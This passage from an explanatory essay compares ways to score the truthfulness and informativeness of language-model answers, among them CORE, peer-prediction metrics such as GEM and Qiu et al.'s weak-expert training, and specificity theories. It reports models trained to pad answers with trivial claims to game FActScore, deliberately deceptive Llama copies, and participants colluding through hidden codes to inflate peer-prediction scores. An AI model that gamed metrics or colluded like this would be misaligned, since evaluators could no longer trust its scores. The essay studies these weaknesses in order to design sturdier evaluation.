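| Model and style | *FActScore* | *FActScore* with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

A GPT-2 trained to state the obvious beats an ordinary Mistral by 28 points without CORE but scores almost nothing with it. Repeating claims helped GPT-2 less than stating the obvious did, probably because a model has to know one true fact about a person before repeating it can help. CORE lowers ordinary Mistral's score by only 4.4 points, so it doesn't seem to penalize normal writing much.

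The pattern held when Jiang and colleagues changed the other parts of the test. With a splitter that cuts text more finely, trivial Mistral scored 75.9% without CORE and 43.6% with it. The finer splitting alone lowered the uncorrected score by 7 points, while ordinary biographies stayed at about 54%, so when claims count equally, the score does depend on how the text is split. With a checker that uses search results instead of Wikipedia, CORE lowered trivial Mistral's score from 84.8% to 29.6%.

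Outside biography, the results were more uneven:

| Domain | Ordinary Mistral, without and with CORE | Trivial Mistral, without and with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Culture and entertainment | 81.5%, 79.7% | 88.7%, 40.4% |
| Geography | 79.9%, 78.3% | 86.7%, 53.7% |
| Medicine | 83.4%, 71.3% | 83.6%, 4.23% |

In medicine, CORE cut the scores of trivial answers nearly to zero, but it also lowered the scores of ordinary answers by 12 points. In geography, it barely changed the scores of ordinary answers, but trivial answers kept more than half of theirs. Ordinary answers still scored higher than trivial ones in every domain, as they should.

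Another experiment tested whether padding could hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, extracted the claims that Wikipedia supported, and had GPT-3.5 falsify each one with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the results into readable summaries, which the researchers then padded with trivial or repetitive sentences. On *FActScore*, a corrupted biography overtook the uncorrupted original after fewer than ten added sentences. With CORE, the corrupted biographies' scores stayed roughly the same however much padding they contained, and never overtook those of the originals. The originals were easy to overtake, since only about half of their claims were supported. But a metric is plainly flawed if padding a half-false text raises its score, and CORE corrected that flaw.

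### Trivia that isn't on the list

CORE only partly follows the view behind it. It uses information to decide which claims to check, but then counts every claim it keeps equally. In the Finley example, the sergeant claim carries 12 bits and the false date 16, yet each makes up half the score. An answer with one modestly informative true claim can get 100%.

Equal counting may also let a model raise its score by adding trivial claims. "Finley was under three meters tall" and "Finley never visited the moon" are not on the bleached list. They are nearly certain given that Finley was a person, so their weights are tiny. But CORE will keep them unless the second model treats them as following from the list or the small subtraction removes them. If the checker also accepts them, ten such claims would raise the Finley biography's score from 1 out of 2 to 11 out of 12. Jiang and colleagues don't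 report a test like this, because they trained their models to exploit *FActScore*, not CORE. Some of the 36% that trivial Mistral kept may come from claims like these.

Scoring claims by their bits would be a better defense. The evaluator could divide the bits in the true claims by the bits in all the claims, which gives the Finley biography 12/28, or 43%. If the ten extra claims carried 0.001 bits each, the score would still be 43%. However, the score would depend heavily on the estimated probabilities. CORE mostly needs the weights to be in the right order, whereas a score in bits requires estimating whether an unusual claim has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million, and a small model could easily get that wrong.

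The bleached list has a similar influence. It describes people in general, so "Adil Rami is a footballer" counts as informative even if the user asked about "the footballer Adil Rami". An evaluator could add "plays football" to a list for footballers, but would have to make many such lists, and each would require a decision about what readers already know. "Is famous" is a doubtful entry even on the general list. It is a safe claim about a film star and quite a surprising one about a minor civil servant, but CORE treats it as uninformative in both cases.

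Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE depends on the quality of its models. They tried three models for judging whether one claim follows from another, and the scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. This is reassuring, but the comparison used ordinary Mistral biographies, where the choice of model is least likely to matter. It also didn't vary the model that estimates probabilities. That model estimates each claim's probability given the bleached list, not the other claims in the answer, so closely related claims can each get full weight if neither strictly follows from the other. "She worked in Paris for ten years" and "She lived in Paris for ten years" would both count in full, although each makes the other very likely.

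CORE has an optional correction for relevance, which surprisal doesn't measure. A language model classifies the sentence containing a claim as relevant or not, and the program multiplies the claim's weight by 1 if it is and by 0 if it isn't. That should remove the serial number of Finley's army rifle if the number has its own sentence, but the number stays in if it shares a sentence with the date of the first forecast. The correction also gives no extra weight to the relevant claim that the user most needed to know.

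## Scoring information when nobody can check the truth

CORE uses surprisal to decide which claims to check, but it still needs Wikipedia or a search engine to check them. Often no such source exists. Reference works don't record whether a review of a new paper is perceptive or whether a survey respondent really likes a brand, and evaluators may not know the right answer to a question they put to a strong AI system. A family of methods called *peer prediction* scores answers without an answer key. These methods credit an answer for helping to predict what other people or models independently said, beyond what anyone could have predicted without it.

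### Answers that are more common than expected

Dražen Prelec of MIT published an influential version, the *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of people will choose each option. An answer then earns

log₂(share of people who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

This encourages honesty if people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever fallen asleep at work, and everyone starts by thinking the true share is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. People who have done it lean toward the higher figure and predict 50%, while people who haven't predict 33%.

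If the true share is 60% and everyone is honest, the average prediction is about 43% (Prelec uses a geometric average). "Yes" is then more common than predicted and earns 0.50 bits, while "no" loses 0.49. If the true share is 20%, "yes" loses 0.85 bits and "no" earns 0.35. Someone who has fallen asleep at work puts a 75% chance on the higher share, and so expects 0.75 × 0.50 − 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.16 bits from saying "yes". The other expectations follow in the same way:

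| Respondent | Expected bits from "yes" | Expected bits from "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has fallen asleep at work | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| Has not | −0.40 | 0.07 |

Both kinds of people do best by telling the truth, even though nobody can check their answers. If everyone had correctly predicted the share of people giving each answer, either answer would earn zero.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. The researchers had invented a third of the items. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented items, and participants whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims.

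The same comparison can find a correct answer that most people miss. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is a large, famous city. Those who know it isn't can foresee that others will make this mistake, so "no" is more common than the crowd predicted. According to MIT News, Prelec and two colleagues found that choosing this "surprisingly popular" answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, on questions that ranged from state capitals to skin diagnoses.

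### Predicting one review from another

Nobody can state the probability of every review that another person might write. A language model can do this roughly, because it assigns a probability to any text. An evaluator can therefore have the model predict another answer twice, with and without the answer being scored, and award

log₂ P(other answer given this answer) − log₂ P(other answer)

This is the same ratio that gave the lazy doctor a score of zero, except that the other answer replaces the patient's true condition. Its average over many items is the *mutual information* between the two answers, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

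Suppose a model gives a 2% chance that a paper's second reviewer will mention a gap in the main proof, then raises this to 32% after reading a first review that points out the gap. If the second reviewer does mention it, the first review scores log₂(0.32/0.02) = 4 bits. If not, the first review loses about half a bit. A first review that said only that the paper contains a proof, which everyone could foresee, would leave the prediction at 2% and score log₂(0.02/0.02) = 0 bits.

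A lazy reviewer can still earn something by paraphrasing the abstract, because this helps to predict any other review of the same paper. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, deal with this by showing the predicting model a summary of the paper beforehand. With invented probabilities, and a careful review that also covers what the abstract says, the effect looks like this:

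| What the model has seen | P(other review) | Bits gained over seeing nothing | Bits gained over seeing the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/1,024 | 0 | |
| The abstract, or a review that paraphrases it | 1/64 | 4 | 0 |
| A careful review | 1/16 | 6 | 2 |

The careful review scores 2 bits more than the lazy one either way, but the lazy reviewer no longer gets two thirds of the careful reviewer's score. The summary moves the baseline from someone who knows nothing to someone who has read the abstract. Lu and colleagues score reviewers by the first logarithm alone. They point out that subtracting the second doesn't change the incentives, since nothing the reviewer writes can affect it.

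One test of the idea used 300 papers submitted to the 2020 ICLR machine learning conference. It replaced human reviews with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which stood in for lower-effort reviewers. The human reviews scored higher on average. With the abstract as the baseline, their lead over GPT-4 grew from 0.14 to 0.36 standard deviations of the difference in scores. Since the differences roughly followed a bell curve, a human review would have beaten its GPT-4 replacement about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. The scores are therefore useful for comparing groups of reviewers, but an unreliable basis for paying someone for a single review.

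*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turns the method into GEM, a metric for AI-written text. GEM does subtract the baseline, and a variant called GEM-S includes a summary in the baseline. On student reviews an instructor had graded, the rank correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o judging the reviews directly.

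The direct judge was easier to fool, though. When Claude 3 Sonnet wrote reviews from the abstract alone, GPT-4o rated them 0.72 standard deviations higher than the human reviews they replaced, while GEM-S rated them 0.57 lower. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review also raised GPT-4o's ratings, but not the GEM or GEM-S scores.

The choice of baseline even changed who scored highest. Several large models outscored human reviewers on GEM, and on GEM-S when the summary was the abstract. When the summary also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the humans came first. Xu and colleagues attribute this to strong models being good at retrieving these points, which human reviewers often don't bother to repeat.

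### Training a large model with a tiny one

Peer prediction might also help people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried it for both evaluation and training. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's full answer, with and without seeing another participant's answer.
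3. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns the difference between the two log probabilities.
4. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up the results.

The expert never has to say which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. If everyone else is honest, no participant can then expect to gain by changing its answer, because the expected score is the mutual information between the answers, and changing an answer without learning anything new can't increase that. Being honest here means reporting one's own answer, which may be wrong.

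Assuming a shared prior is unrealistic, since different models may learn from different data. A second theorem allows priors to differ if the pool of participants and experts is large and diverse enough, but the pool may have to be very large. The size the theorem requires depends on how strongly one answer can predict another and how far the priors disagree. Suppose those two quantities add up to 5 and the question has four options. Guaranteeing with 95% probability that a participant can gain at most 0.5 by lying then takes about 720 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Smaller pools may well work, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

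For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues damaged Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions on subjects from mathematics to law. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 0.135 billion parameters. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the damaged model on 120,000 of these pairs to prefer higher-scoring answers.

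The damaged model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It did better than when the researchers chose the pairs by asking SmolLM or a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. But the same training barely affected an undamaged Llama, so it restored lost truthfulness but added little. Three of the four copies were honest, and the damaged model may largely have learned to imitate them.

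Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores detect deception. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than 100-fold. This doesn't make it the better method in general. In another test, they measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

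| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

An evaluator with a 7-billion-parameter model should apparently just ask it which answers are good. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out the answer alone, so it learns little from another participant's answer. That would explain why the correlation shrinks toward zero, but not why it turns negative.

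The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Do two answers describe the same thing?

GEM and Qiu's algorithm need the probabilities that a language model gives to each piece of text, which many companies don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead ask a model whether two answers seem to come from the same source, such as the same article. The score is

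share of same-source pairs recognized + share of different-source pairs recognized − 1

If the model correctly labels 90% of the same-source pairs and 80% of the others, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the answers are so vague that the model labels 60% of both kinds of pair "same source", the score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. The score estimates a version of mutual information based on *total variation*, which measures the difference between two distributions and can't exceed 1. Robertson and Koyejo prefer this version because logarithmic information can be very hard to certify. In their worst case, doubling the sample raises the maximum an evaluator can certify by only 2 bits.

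Researchers tested the method on translations, summaries and peer reviews. A pair of faithful answers outscored a pair with one manipulated or low-effort answer 73% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 66% when it judged quality directly, even with access to the source. On peer reviews, the method barely beat chance, at 54%.

Some scores are odd. News summaries that invented conspiracy theories scored 0.62, almost as high as human-written summaries at 0.64. The direct judge did far worse, giving the conspiracy theories 0.70 and the human summaries 0.23.

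*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that GEM and the same-source test are variants of one design, and used that design to build a new metric. The metric breaks another answer to the same question into statements and has a model check how many of them the scored answer supports. It then subtracts the support for statements taken from an answer to an unrelated question. Generic remarks support both sets about equally, so their effect on the score cancels out.

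The paper tests whether a metric agrees with human ratings, whether removing information lowers the score, and whether rewording or padding raises it:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, four datasets | Losses of information it missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Same-source test | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
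| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Four direct judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

Direct judges generally agree best with people but are by far the easiest to manipulate. This weakness matters a great deal if developers use the score as a training reward, but little if nobody is trying to raise it. However, five of the seven datasets supplied trusted reference answers, so most of this evidence comes from cases with something like an answer key. Xu and colleagues (2026) also used a fixed list of manipulations, and they acknowledge that a model trained against the metric might discover new ones.

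### What else two answers can share

Answers can predict each other for reasons unrelated to truth. If language models tend to repeat the same wrong date for Finley's first forecast, one model's error predicts another's and earns credit. The only model to give the right date might earn nothing. Robertson and Koyejo say that their method measures information shared with peers rather than correctness.

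Qiu and colleagues reply that a well-informed participant can help the expert predict other participants' mistakes, because someone who solves a tricky problem often sees where others will go wrong. This is plausible for mathematics, where correct working shows where mistakes are likely, but less so for a question whose answer is just a date. This may partly explain why their scores rose with accuracy in mathematics but fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge.

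Answers also share a style. Lu and colleagues and the GEM researchers both have a language model rewrite all reviews in a standard form before scoring them. Without this step, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell from 0.43 to 0.30. But rewriting can't help if all the other answers come from one model. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote every reference review, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score, so they want people to write some of the reviews.

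Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose all participants end their answers with an eight-digit number, calculated from the question by a method the expert can't reproduce. The expert gives the number a probability of one in 100 million at first, but can copy it after seeing another answer. Each answer could gain up to 26.6 bits from a number that doesn't help answer the question. The honesty theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a participant that acts alone and works from its own private answer.

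Robertson and Koyejo tried a mild version of this by inserting short codes derived from the context. The codes raised the scores of all three information-based methods they tested. Their own method still distinguished good answers from bad ones 71% of the time, down from 77%. They didn't test participants that add source-specific details to increase the overlap, whether or not the details are useful.

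Deceptive models may be able to outscore honest ones without a plan. Qiu and colleagues ran four copies of Llama and gave some of them the same instruction to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least half of the copies were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four copies were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three.

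They also checked whether the method merely rewards resemblance to an honest majority. It still worked with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

Even under the theorem's assumptions, honesty is only one equilibrium. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", the answers predict each other just as well. By the theorem, no other equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but some may score the same. An expert that has learned ordinary language will probably take "yes" to mean yes, so this particular swap is unlikely.

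A shared shortcut is more worrying, because students who grade essays by length may agree more closely than students who read them. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work on peer grading in which the best equilibrium for the graders was one where they all used a low-effort shortcut. Adding the essay's length to the baseline would remove the reward for grading by length, just as adding the abstract does for reviews, but the evaluator has to identify the shortcut first.

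Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. The same test could show whether higher scores go with higher accuracy in a given subject, as they did in mathematics, or with lower accuracy, as they did in general knowledge.

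## The case for scoring specificity and importance

Suppose someone asks an AI system who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English. "An Indian poet" is a partial answer. The translator's shoe size may well carry more bits of information, but it doesn't answer the question at all. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use this example in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* to explain why some true statements about the right person deserve no credit.

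On this view, a claim's score depends on how well it answers the question, regardless of how probable it was beforehand. Some versions score specificity, or how finely a claim narrows down the possible answers. Others score importance, or how much the person asking needs the claim.

### Trading truth against detail

The philosopher Isaac Levi worked out a theory of specificity in a 1967 book, *Gambling with Truth*, and later restated it in *Degrees of Belief* (Levi, 2005). Levi starts with a question and a list of its possible answers. A response can pick one of them or leave several open. It earns credit for being true and separate credit for its content, which is 1 − m. In the simplest version, m is the share of the possible answers that the response leaves open. Truth must get at least half the weight, so that no false response can beat a true one. After some tidying up, the expected value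 of a response is

p − b × m

Here p is the belief that the response is true, and b, which Levi calls boldness, is the weight on content divided by the weight on truth, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Barack Obama's birthplace, an example in *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025), has correct answers at several levels, including Honolulu, Hawaii and the United States. Now suppose a model is less sure where somebody else was born, and has narrowed the possibilities to ten cities. It gives Honolulu 75%, Hilo (also in Hawaii) 7%, three cities on the US mainland 5% each, and five foreign cities 0.6% each. The expected values are:

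| Response | Cities left open | p | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honolulu" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | **0.66** |
| "Hawaii" | 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | **0.70** | 0.64 |
| "The United States" | 5 | 0.97 | **0.82** | 0.67 | 0.52 |

A cautious model should name the country, a bolder one the state, and a very bold one the city. The model can find the right answer more simply by considering each city separately, since p and m are both sums over the cities. It drops any city whose probability is below b/10, so it drops Hilo once b passes 0.7.

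The best response also depends on what the person wants to know. If they asked only for the state, "Honolulu" rules out no more states than "Hawaii" does and is less likely to be true. "Hawaii" is therefore the better answer, however bold the model is.

Levi keeps m separate from belief. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had used a single probability for both purposes. If m equaled p, the expected value would be (1 − b) × p, and the best response would be the most probable one, "somewhere".

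### What makes a good guess

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, build on Levi's theory but change the formula. Their example is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. In recent years, 38% of applicants with the same choice went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" seems a reasonable guess about where Latif will go, and so does "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" seems odd, although at 62% it is more probable than "Yale". They propose that people choose the guess with the highest value of

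p × J^(1 − m)

where J is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. The best guess about Latif is "one of those four" when J is below 1.67, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" up to 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" up to 10.25, and "Yale" above that. "Harvard" is never best, because "Yale" is equally specific and more probable. Nor is "Yale, and it's cold in London today", because the weather makes the guess less likely to be true without ruling out another school. A model therefore can't improve a guess by adding irrelevant facts.

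Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives every false guess zero, while Levi's gives it −b × m, so a false "Honolulu" loses less than a false "the United States". Under Levi's formula, a contradiction scores zero because it leaves no answers open, and this is better than any false guess. Dorst and Mandelkern object that a contradiction can also score better than a sensible guess. If Latif has a 38% chance of going to Yale and b is 0.8, guessing that he will go has an expected value of 0.38 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.02, which is lower than the zero for "he will and he won't".

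Both theories let the wording of a question change the best answer. "Yale" can be the best guess about where Latif will go, while "no" is the best guess about whether he will go to Yale. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that this conflicts with a basic requirement of rational inquiry, that our guesses cohere. An AI system scored this way could contradict itself and still get the best available expected score on both questions. The two answers would no longer mislead anyone if the system also said that Yale was 38% likely.

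### How people choose and judge precision

People seem to want specific answers, sometimes more than true ones. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In one, participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the answer.

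Neither Levi nor Dorst and Mandelkern would allow this, since they never rank a false answer above a true one. But "140–150" misses by only nine countries, and its midpoint is slightly closer to 159 than the midpoint of "50–300". The result shows that people forgive near misses in numbers, but not that they would accept the wrong birthplace because it was precise.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, measure such misses by dividing the distance from the range's midpoint to the truth by the range's width. For the United Nations question, "120–140" misses by about 1.5 widths and "130–132" by 14. The second range has a slightly closer midpoint, but it is far too narrow for the size of its error.

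They also studied how people choose the width of a range. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group picked from scales with coarser or finer divisions, as if a friend had asked. The second gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The groups' ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the others', and would typically have needed to be 17 times as wide to contain the truth 95% of the time.

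The widths were still informative. Within each group, the average correlation between a person's widths and errors was between 0.71 and 0.82. In the first group, people saved precise answers for questions they knew more about. Their answers on the finest scale were right 56% of the time, but only 5% would have been right if they had used that scale for every question. Readers can therefore learn something from how precise an answer is, as long as they treat the range as a rough guide to the error and don't expect it to contain the truth.

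This breaks down when people know very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people then often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they were free to be vaguer. The option of saying "don't know" let them avoid this. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize "I don't know" less heavily than an error would let language models do the same.

People also differ in how much risk of error they will accept to give a more specific answer. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes an experiment with boxes of colored balls. When a box held six balls of one color, three of another, two of a third and one of a fourth, about half of the participants guessed one color and about half guessed two. By Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, the first group has a J above about 5.1 and the second a J between about 2.2 and 5.1. An evaluator who chooses a single J will therefore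 be wrong about many readers.

### Counting claims up to a target

A biography has no short list of possible answers to rule out, so evaluators of long answers need a substitute for m. The simplest is a target number of true claims. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, works like *FActScore* but checks claims with Google Search and combines precision with progress toward the target. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same score, called F1@K. If an answer makes C claims, of which S are supported, then

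precision = S/C

recall = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When S is at most K, this simplifies to 2S/(C + K). A model that writes only one safe sentence now scores badly, which fixes a weakness of factual precision.

The target is hard to justify, however. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models made on each type of task, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A biography with 13 claims, all true, scores 67% when K is 26. If adding terser models to the test lowered K to 13, the same biography would score 100%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and another 43.5, and they attribute the difference to the second version writing about half as many sentences. For comparison, GPT-4o had the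 highest average of the 16 models they tested, at 66.5.

Padding works even better here than on *FActScore*. Take an answer with ten claims, six of them true. With K = 26, it scores 12/36, or 33%. Add 20 variations on "X is a person" and it scores 52/56, or 93%, because the padding raises both precision and recall. Song and colleagues did improve claim extraction. They found that SAFE produced trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and overlapping ones such as "Longwood House is a place" and "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum". Their own program extracts only verifiable claims, and human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. But a verifiable claim can still be trivial. By their definition, "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" is verifiable, and "Finley was a person" seems to be too.

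### Grading answers by level of detail

A better method for short factual questions is to list the correct answers from finest to coarsest. Yona, Aharoni and Geva did this for 12,452 questions in a test called GRANOLA QA. For the actress Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. A language model wrote the coarser answers with the help of short descriptions from Wikidata, an online database. Yona and colleagues count an answer as accurate if it matches any level. They score its informativeness as

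e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the level it matches, starting from 1 for the finest, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. A wrong answer gets zero.

Yona and colleagues tested two PaLM 2 models, which are now very old. With ordinary prompting, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models gave precise answers even when they couldn't do so reliably. ChatGPT did the same when asked for the birthday of the economist Mark Bils, giving three different dates in 1958, the correct year. The researchers then had a program collect several answers to each question and report what they had in common, such as "1958". Accepting coarser answers now raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For the smaller model, wrong answers fell from 50% to about 36%. Telling the model to decline questions it couldn't answer reduced errors about as much, but it declined around 20% of the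 questions, compared with 7% when the program was used.

The formula treats every step down the list as equal, though steps can differ greatly. Another list in the test goes from "Friedrich Hayek" straight to "an economist", which loses far more information than going from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex. Equal steps also change which answers are best in the birthplace example. "Hawaii" is never the best answer, while "the United States" is best when λ is below 0.13 and "Honolulu" is best when it is above.

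Yona and colleagues also acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model that knows nothing about a person with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" and often be right. This guess gets the same score as an answer based on real knowledge, a fault that surprisal was meant to correct.

### Scoring the claims that matter most

Specificity doesn't help when a long answer is full of precise facts but gets the main one wrong. If someone asks how many planets there are, an answer can describe all eight correctly, say that there are nine, and still have high factual precision. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, have GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question. Their metric, VITAL, ignores all but the vital ones:

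VITAL precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims

To test it, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then change or remove the most important piece of information in each answer. In one case it changed Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. For questions with a single answer, the average scores were:

| Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
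| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

These answers averaged about 22 claims, of which about four were vital. One false claim lowers precision by 4.5 points if it is one of 22 and by 25 points if it is one of four, so the difference in sensitivity comes mostly from the number of claims scored. Removing the key fact barely affects either precision score, because it adds no false claim. VITAL recall detects the omission by comparing the answer with a list of vital facts drawn from source documents.

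The test also favored VITAL, because GPT-4o both chose the most important fact to falsify and decided which claims were important, and the two choices probably agreed most of the time. On open-ended requests such as biographies, falsifying a key fact lowered VITAL precision by 7 points and *FActScore* by 5, so VITAL had little advantage. Wanner and colleagues explain that it isn't clear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. GPT-4o labeled about 11 of the 29 claims in these answers as vital.

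Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the labels with graded weights and concentrate on what an answer leaves out. They call a preset target such as K "inherently brittle", because the right number of facts depends on the question. Their program retrieves documents, extracts reference facts, and has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. It rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to get a weight. The score is

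weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all reference facts

Suppose the question is when Finley began forecasting tornadoes. "March 1884" gets the top ratings for specificity and importance, which give it a weight of 2. The number of districts has a weight of 0.75, and Finley's service in the Signal Corps has a weight of 0.5. An answer that gives only the last two covers 67% of the facts but 38% of the weight. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has a weight of zero, so adding trivia can't raise the score.

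Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered the most important facts better than the full set of facts. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That was true of the biographies and one other set of prompts, but on a third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The biography figures are hard to trust because GPT-4o mini's precision was 13%, whereas Min and colleagues had measured 58% for the older ChatGPT on the same 183 people. The retrieved documents probably lacked the information needed to confirm many of the true claims.

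Any report of recall also has to include precision, because a model can raise its recall by writing more. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact. It had the highest recall of the six models, at 44%, and the lowest precision, at 29%.

### Who decides what is important?

All of this depends on a judgment of importance, which in practice usually comes from a language model. Jafari and colleagues defend adding relevance to salience partly because it gave the most robust recall across models and datasets, but this doesn't show that the weights match what readers need. Wanner and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from, but suggest they would have to reflect users' preferences. Levi's theory is more permissive and lets m reflect simplicity, explanatory power or even "congeniality with some theological, ideological or political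 agenda".

A defender can reply that surprisal depends on a model's judgment too, since CORE gets its probabilities from a small language model. Importance may well be easier to judge than surprisal, because the evaluator can see the question but has to guess what the reader already knows. This reply is good for "How many planets are there?" but much weaker for "Tell me about George Washington", where it is hard to tell from the question what the person wants. Open-ended requests like this also give models the most freedom to pad.

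### When specificity and surprisal disagree

Latif's choice of law school shows how far apart the two measures can be. If we take the past shares as baseline probabilities, a response that turns out to be true earns:

| True response | Schools ruled out | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yale" | 3 of 4 | 1.4 |
| "NYU" | 3 of 4 | 3.1 |
| "Yale or Harvard" | 2 of 4 | 0.56 |
| "Not Yale" | 1 of 4 | 0.69 |

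"Yale" and "NYU" are equally specific, but "NYU" carries more than twice as many bits. The two measures rank the last two responses in opposite orders, since "not Yale" is less specific but more surprising. Dorst and Mandelkern think specificity is the right measure for a guess, because "Yale" and "NYU" both answer the question completely. That measure seems right for someone who wants to know where to send Latif's mail. But someone judging the forecaster should care that anybody with the past figures could have said "Yale", while a correct "NYU" suggests that the forecaster knew something about Latif.

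On yes-or-no questions, scoring by specificity gives every correct forecast the same credit, because "tornado" and "no tornado" each rule out one of two answers. Gilbert's imaginary forecaster therefore beats Finley again. Levi's formula can be adjusted to fix this, because m doesn't have to be a simple count. If the evaluator sets b to 1 and m to the base rate of the outcome that was forecast, forecasters who always say "tornado" or always say "no tornado" score zero in total, while Finley scores 52 out of a possible 100. But the evaluator is then once again giving more credit to claims that were less probable beforehand.

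## Alerts and other yes-or-no calls when the event is rare

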